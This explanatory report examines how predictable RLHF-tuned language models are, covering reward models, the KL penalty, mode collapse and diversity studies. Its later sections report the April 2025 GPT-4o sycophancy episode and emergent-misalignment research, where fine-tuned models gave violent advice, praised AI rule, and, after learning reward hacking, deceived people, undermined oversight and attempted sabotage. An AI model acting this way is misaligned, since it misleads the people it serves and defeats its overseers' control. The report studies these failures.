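# How predictable are RLHF-tuned language models, and do memory and agentic operation change this?

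## What does RLHF do to a language model, and what would it mean to predict one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning an AI system towards behaviour that people prefer. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, then applied it to language models from 2019. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses the name for methods that combine three processes: collecting human evaluations of a system's outputs, fitting a "reward model" that approximates those evaluations, and optimising the system to score well with the reward model. Developers have tuned all the leading chatbots with some version of this method. People who build on these models or regulate them would like to know in advance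 what the models will do. How far that is possible depends on what the tuning changes and on what counts as prediction.

### The base model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and a difference of one token near the start can change the rest of the reply. Developers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but chat products usually keep some of it.

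Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of training data at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares a base model with a tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model tuned by the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

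To continue documents well, a model needs more than grammar. It has to track what each character knows and wants in a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, and reproduce the tempers and opinions of the people posting in a forum thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, therefore compares a base model to an author with a large stock of characters, or personas. One of these is a helpful assistant. In 2021, researchers got an untuned model to play this character just by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model can also play other characters, including rude and dishonest ones, so predicting a base model requires first working out what kind of document it is continuing.

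### RLHF in three steps

The standard RLHF method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

The contractors first wrote the answers a good assistant would give to about 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining.

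Then came comparisons, since it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. On a set of 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data piled up quickly. OpenAI used them to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer produces a single number, the score r, in place of a next token. The score has a definite meaning. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

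P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a single score doesn't measure how good a response is.

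The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate check, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. That is close to the best one could hope for when contractors disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, and this disagreement also made the training target imprecise.

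The last step is reinforcement learning. On 31,000 further prompts the model wrote its own responses, the reward model scored each response as a whole, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In its basic form the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, x a prompt, y a response drawn from π, and π₀ the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), that is, of how much likelier the response has become. A response that the tuned model gives twice as readily as its predecessor contributes log 2, or about 0.69. One that has gone from a chance of one in a million to near certainty contributes almost 14. The coefficient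 β converts these amounts into units of reward. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it chase the score, often at some cost in the variety of its outputs.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. According to Lambert, with too much optimisation the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, as the model learns to sound confident and write long answers, or to repeat rare tokens that the reward model overrates.

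Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the models were the same size, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. Ouyang and colleagues inferred that the tuned models were more reliable and easier to control. They also noted that they had tuned the models to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

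### What "RLHF-tuned" covers in 2026

RLHF in this narrow sense is now one of several stages of post-training, the usual term for everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Four additions to RLHF matter for what follows.

Much of the feedback now comes from AI. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong model less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks replace the contractors' rankings. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, whereas AI data is consistent but biased, so its unintended effects appear systematically in the tuned model. People still provide some feedback. In the June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release)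 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

According to the same document, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in "Claude's constitution". OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Outsiders can use such specifications to compare what a model does with what its makers intended, though how hard each company works to make its model comply is mostly unknown. Developers also train for personality. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture in Lambert's RLHF Book course, defines character training as post-training that builds traits, values and manner into the model's weights to create a stable persona that underlies every conversation. According to the lecture, asking for a persona in the prompt works surprisingly well, but the result is not stable.

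Reinforcement learning has also spread to tasks that a program can check. If a maths problem has a known answer, or code has tests to pass, developers don't need a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised this approach in early 2025 with its R1 model, which used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since. Developers also train models in tool use this way, where the model takes many actions, such as searching or running code, and receives a single reward at the end. This training rewards any output that passes the check, whereas preference tuning rewards output that reads well to a judge.

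"RLHF-tuned" is therefore best read as shorthand for all of post-training. An experiment comparing a base model with its chat version measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages, so it cannot by itself show that the reinforcement learning step caused a difference.

The result of RLHF is still a probability distribution. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over characters, and each post-training example counts as evidence about the assistant. Characters who would have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it. Chance and the text of the conversation still affect which version of the assistant appears in a given run. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. On a rival view, the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant. But the part of their claim that matters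 for prediction is modest and hard to dispute: tuning changes the probabilities, which still depend on the preceding text.

### Memory and agents

The model's context is everything it reads in a given run, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so by default nothing carries over from one session to the next. With persistent memory, software stores information from earlier sessions, such as facts about the user or a summary of past work, and adds it to the model's context in later ones.

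An agent is a model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a computer command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses again, until it judges the task finished. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, describes engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand.

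### Four senses of "predictable"

People mostly want to predict a model's dispositions, which are its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain kinds of situations. The loose claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request becomes testable when it is stated as a rate, such as 30% of the time. "Predictability" can refer to several different questions about such a rate.

Repeatability is how often the same input gives the same result, which can mean either the same wording or the same outcome. The distinction matters because two refusals can be worded very differently. Cross-context consistency is how far a disposition holds when the wording, framing, subject or the model's assigned role changes. Forecastability is how accurately a developer or outside tester can predict the rates of a model's behaviors before observing them. Self-prediction is accurate when what a model says it would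 do matches what it does.

A model's behavior can be easy to predict in aggregate even when its repeatability is poor. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request, such as one for instructions on opening a lock without its key, in 30% of runs. The best guess for any single run is that the model will comply, which is wrong 30% of the time, and two runs in a row have the same outcome only 58% of the time. Yet over a million independent runs, the number of refusals will almost certainly fall between 299,000 and 301,000. A forecaster can get close to this figure without understanding the model, because a thousand trial runs are enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about three percentage points.

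Without the random draw, by contrast, the model either always refuses this request or never does. Its behavior is then almost perfectly repeatable, but a person who has not yet tried the request may have no idea whether the model will refuse.

The 30% refusal rate also applies only to one request in one setting. If the user mentions that she is a locksmith, the rate might drop to 2%; if the request appears halfway through a long story about a burglary, it might rise to 60%. Someone who had measured only the original wording would then predict the rate badly, even though the model had not changed. The model might also answer "no, I would help" every time someone asks whether it would refuse. That answer would be repeatable and true of most runs, but it would mislead a developer who needed to know about the 30% that end in refusal.

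Persistent memory and agentic operation complicate this example in different ways. With memory, the context may already contain the note about the locksmith from a conversation months ago, so two users who type identical words may not be giving the model the same input. An agent may face the same kind of decision many times within one job. If it faces ten such requests and the 30% chance of refusal applies to each independently, the chance of at least one refusal is 97%.

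## Why does RLHF make outputs more uniform?

Tuned models repeat themselves much more than the base models they come from. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) illustrates this with the request "Tell me a joke about coffee". On five separate runs, a tuned model gives the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most likely value of a distribution. Mode collapse should make a model easier to predict, but how much easier depends on what causes the uniformity and whether it extends beyond the wording of a single reply.

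### The mathematics of the KL penalty

One cause lies in the RLHF objective itself. For a single prompt, with the KL penalty written out, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y and π₀ is the starting model, as before. The distribution that maximises J has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the second equation for r(y), which gives β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute that into the first. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

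J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π = π\*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. An ideally trained model thus gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

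Suppose two synonyms fit a sentence equally well. The starting model picks each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the first. If the reward model has learned this split exactly, the exponential of the difference between the two words' scores equals the odds of the human preference, 60/40 or 1.5. Dividing the rewards by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the ideally trained model uses the first word about 98% of the time.

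*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the share of replies that would contain the first word at several values of β, starting each time from an even split.

| Raters who prefer the first word | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
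| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. When β is at the low end of its usual range, the model almost always produces the response raters prefer, even if they barely prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues looked for the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tuned it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. When they asked the model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name and family relationship. Both sample stories they print feature a Dr Amelia and her father. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the token probabilities, introduced other characters but also produced strings of non-words.

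The same sharpening should damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had worsened GPT-4's calibration on question answering. Under the formula, training pushes the probability of the preferred answer towards 1 whether or not that answer is correct, which may explain the result. A probability near 1 from a tuned model is therefore good evidence that the model will give the same answer again, but much weaker evidence that the answer is true.

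The starting distribution also matters, because the reweighting multiplies each starting probability. If the starting model used the raters' favourite word in only one reply in a thousand, the same reweighting with β = 0.1 would raise its share to just 5%. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority preference virtually disappears from the tuned model's outputs, and show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. For Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, they drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared how likely each was. The starting models usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly split. Differences in length may explain the starting models' uneven split, since each extra token lowers the probability of a whole response.

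These results describe the end point of ideal training, and real training usually stops short of it. Some reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which makes the optimum more extreme, because always giving the highest-scoring response scores higher on average than any mixture, even if only 51% of raters prefer that response. When several responses tie for first place, the objective doesn't favor any of them, but the learning process may. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that standard training updates each outcome in proportion to its current probability. If two equally good answers start at 30% and 20%, the first gets the larger boost and pulls further ahead. In a small grid world with four equally good destinations, a standard algorithm ended up sending most runs to one of them.

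### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the calculation has taken the raters' preferences as given. Zhang and colleagues argue that those preferences are themselves tilted towards the commonplace. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater may score a conventional answer above an unusual one of the same quality. The paper calls this typicality bias and adds it to the reward as a separate term:

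r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is how well the response does its job, the base model's probability π₀(y) is a proxy for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical response tended to score higher on helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07. Correctness is only one part of quality, though. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the measured bias could be sound judgement.

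Putting the biased reward into the formula for π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good responses, only the first factor differs. Any positive α raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which favours responses that were already more likely. If the power were 5, a 60/40 split in the starting model would become 88/12. The measured α cannot be used directly in the formula, because it comes from probabilities per token and the formula uses those of whole responses. A request for a joke has many acceptable answers and no best one, so even a slight bias in the starting model can determine which joke the tuned model favours. A forecaster with access to the base model might then be able to guess which stock joke that will be.

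### Measuring the narrowing

Researchers documented the loss of variety before they agreed on its causes. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised tuning with RLHF on two base models. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike the training data, but their outputs were considerably less diverse. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later found strong uniformity across many model families and sizes.

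In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked at where repetition occurs in a reply. They drew 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts from base models and their RLHF-tuned versions, with sampling settings that made the overall variety of phrases similar. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's replies to a prompt. They then aligned the replies with software made for comparing biological sequences and found identical passages of at least 30 characters, which they call anchor spans, that recur at the same place in many replies. For example, a hundred tuned-model answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript contained the same passages in the same order, with free variation in between, while the base models' answers had no such shared structure.

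When generating text, the tuned models also gave the top token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, however, they were slightly less certain than the base models and worse at predicting the next token. Li and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is hard to avoid, because a model can produce a long coherent answer only if its later steps are largely predictable from the earlier ones.

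Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, put a single number on the narrowing, the branching factor. It is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N its length in tokens. It can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model that chose evenly among four tokens every time would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always produced the same text would have a branching factor of 1.

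The main experiments used base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 50 sampled outputs to estimate each value. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the sampler kept only the most likely tokens that together covered 90% of the probability. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and continuations of random characters. Tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the first few positions of a reply.

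Even the lower figure leaves plenty of room for variation. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens, the model would have the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely replies. A tuned model may therefore almost never repeat a long answer word for word, even though each token is easy to guess.

In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer. It fell even on random characters, which have no meaning. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Unexpected feedback in a simple one-step agent task also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily tuned models. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own previous words, while tuning sets how low the branching factor starts and how fast it falls.

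A low branching factor also makes a model's performance less dependent on the sampler. Switching from cautious to loose sampling reduced the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science and maths questions by 19%, but the tuned version's by only 3%. The difference was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, with losses of 31% for the base version and 20% for the tuned one.

Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning has such a large effect at the start of a reply because it steers the model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. To test this, they had the 70-billion-parameter base model write most of each answer, with the small tuned Llama supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of the supplied words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A few words in the right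 style are evidently enough to produce much of the narrowing, though the experiment does not rule out other effects of tuning.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

Much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning, the stage the formula describes. Yang and colleagues measured one public RLHF pipeline on story writing. Training the model to imitate sample answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference tuning then lowered it only to 2.17, whether by DPO or by PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF. The stage that causes the larger drop can differ even between versions of the same model. In OLMo 2, an open model, it was training on supervised examples in the 7-billion-parameter version and DPO in the 13-billion-parameter version.

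Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the newer Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from every training stage. The "Think" line reasons at length before it answers, while the "Instruct" line answers directly. The team drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used a second model, which turns sentences into numerical vectors, to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

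| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Both lines went through the same sequence of methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. Think's supervised examples came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began its supervised training from the Think model and had to regain some of the variety already lost. A third set of models skipped the first two stages, going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the diversity. However, their rewards came largely from automatic checks, so this result does not rule out that reinforcement learning on human preferences reduces diversity.

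Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%. Karouzos and colleagues separated the effect of fewer wrong answers from narrowing among correct answers. The narrowing made up 83% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions, but 38% on a set of short programming problems.

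### Wording, subject and stance

Tuning may fix the form of an answer while leaving the content freer. The anchor spans are consistent with this, as are the nudging experiments, in which stylistic openings produced much of the effect. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think also made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks while slightly widening the range of meanings.

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, offers some further support from tests of ten small models. The tests varied the phrasing or setting of a question, with sampling randomness switched off, and measured how much the answers changed. On a combined scale of this change, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.56 and the tuned version 0.16. The base model's answers shifted a lot in both length and keywords, whereas in tuned models the two were less closely linked. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of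 base and tuned models, and a looser link between length and keywords does not show which of them is steadier.

In the broader Olmo 3 results, by contrast, variety of wording stayed level or increased over post-training as a whole, but variety of meaning fell sharply. On story prompts, the Think model's lexical variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic variety score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all the tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 samples dropped from about 3.4 to 1.8.

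Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the measures capture. Two answers that discuss the same considerations can score as similar in meaning even when they reach opposite verdicts. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another. On PRISM, a collection of contested questions about values, the Think model's answers had converged in meaning but still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's answers did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

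The claim about form is therefore only partly true. Tuning often makes a model's answers follow the same outline and cover the same points, but the exact wording still varies, and in some models the verdict does too. The verdict usually matters most for prediction. A developer who reads ten similar-looking replies to a moral question could easily miss that three of them reach the opposite verdict.

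### Tuned models can also vary too much

The studies above mostly judged uniformity against the base model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared tuned models with people instead. It used the collision ratio, which is the probability that two of the model's answers to a question match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the human population, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's do.

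They tested four tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the smaller Qwen model's was close to 1. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models produced more varied programs than the human programmers.

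Further supervised training on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, all four were within 10% of that level on every survey. With fewer examples, a model could move further away. The smaller Qwen model started near the human level but first rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey. Skobelev and colleagues also note that Kirk's early study found a loss of diversity in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction following. Post-training commonly makes outputs more uniform, but anyone who needs to know how much a particular model varies on a particular task has to measure it.

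### One prompt at a time

All of these measurements concern repeated answers to the same prompt, and the formula for π\* also applies to each prompt separately. In the example of the two synonyms, suppose a slightly different sentence shifts the raters from 60% in favour of the first word to 40%. With β = 0.1, the ideally trained model would then use that word about 2% of the time instead of 98%. Its choice would be highly repeatable on both sentences, but a forecaster who had tested only one of them would almost always be wrong about the other. If the two options were complying with a request and refusing it, a similarly modest shift in the raters' preferences would reverse the model's behaviour.

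A small change to the prompt can be enough to move a model off its usual answer. When asked for five coffee jokes with a probability for each, the model in *Verbalized Sampling* produces five different ones. In the paper's creative-writing tests, such prompts increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes this to different prompts collapsing to different modes. Near-identical replies to one prompt therefore do not show that the model will have the same disposition under a different prompt.

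## Do developers get the dispositions they train for?

Post-training adjusts a model's replies to particular prompts, but developers want dispositions, such as honesty, that also hold on prompts nobody has tried. A reward can reinforce features of the replies that developers didn't mean to encourage. Even when every training example is exactly what the developer intended, the examples fit many different dispositions, which lead to different replies only on other prompts.

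### From raters' habits to a model's habits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced five features of style from human comparisons into reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The comparisons came from Skywork, a public collection that many open reward models are trained on. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

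Good answers to technical questions often contain technical terms, so the small edge for jargon may come from annotators picking answers that were right. To separate a feature's effect from the quality of the answer, the team had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same kind of pairs. On jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, and they picked the technical version far more often than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models had apparently learned to associate these features with quality, and still rewarded them when the quality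 was no better.

For lists, however, the reward models had learned human preferences accurately. They scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. If a developer found the resulting chatbot formulaic, the source would be the raters' preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot against these reward models, but the formula for π\* gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the starting model writes the plain and technical versions equally often, and the reward model has learned exactly the annotators' 54.4% preference, then with β = 0.1 the ideally trained model would write the technical version 85% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a 65.5% preference for lists would lead the model to write the list version 99.8% of the time. A reward model that exaggerates these preferences would push both shares higher. Real training does not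 fully reach this ideal, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

To correct these biases, the team trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labeled the worse one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favored sycophantic answers slightly less than people did, and the extra training pushed them too far in that direction. By contrast, the chatbots that the team tested as judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. Much preference data now comes from AI judges, so replacing human raters can introduce a different bias.

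### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy reached the public on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

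OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds up several weighted reward signals. The April update introduced one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that in some cases memory of the user made the sycophancy worse.

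A modest change in the weight given to one reward signal can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower overall. With β = 0.1, an ideally trained model that started from an even split would then give the flattering reply 12% of the time. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, and the model would give it 88% of the time.

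Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up rates, among other things, so an agreeable model could do well in them for the same reason it did well in training.

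The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI had changed its system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its post describes no experiment that separates the effects of each change. The evidence that nobody measured sycophancy before launch is much stronger than the evidence about which change caused it.

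### Narrow training with broad effects

GPT-4o probably became more flattering because its reward favoured flattery. Researchers have also produced models that misbehave in ways their training examples never showed. Betley, Warncke and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment when they reported it in early 2025, and a later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw.

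According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such answers to those questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked the fine-tuned model for three philosophical thoughts, its reply included the view that AIs should rule the world.

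The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. In a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Training on this version produced little broad misalignment. Since the code was the same, the misalignment must have depended on what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

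Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

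Most of these experiments use supervised examples, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and again found misalignment in many of the domains. The case closest to an ordinary training accident involved reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems did not become broadly misaligned on the main test, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours about a more worrying result, in which a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly and attempted sabotage when researchers used it on a real codebase.

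The size of the effect varies a lot between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on Betley's insecure code and on a matching set of secure code. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to the eight questions for alignment, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
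| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The two Qwen models also lost points after training on harmless code, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2–5% of the time, but the control versions, trained on the same code presented as being for a security course, gave them 5–8% of the time. An undated LessWrong post, *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, reports that under the usual scoring method even a small model fine-tuned on benign data appears misaligned. Low rates of misaligned answers in small models are therefore weak evidence of emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 lost more than 50 points after training on insecure code and none after training on secure code,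 which is much harder to attribute to scoring errors.

### Training as evidence about a character

The leading explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which each training example counts as evidence about which character the assistant is. In the language of probability,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose the assistant is initially 10,000 times as likely to be competent and well-meaning as malicious. A well-meaning programmer includes an unrequested security flaw in one program in a hundred, and a malicious one does so in one in two. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after three examples malice is the likelier explanation by 12.5 to 1. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the odds don't change, which explains the result of the security-course control.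 Training adjusts a network in small steps, not by this calculation, so the example explains the direction of the change but cannot predict its size.

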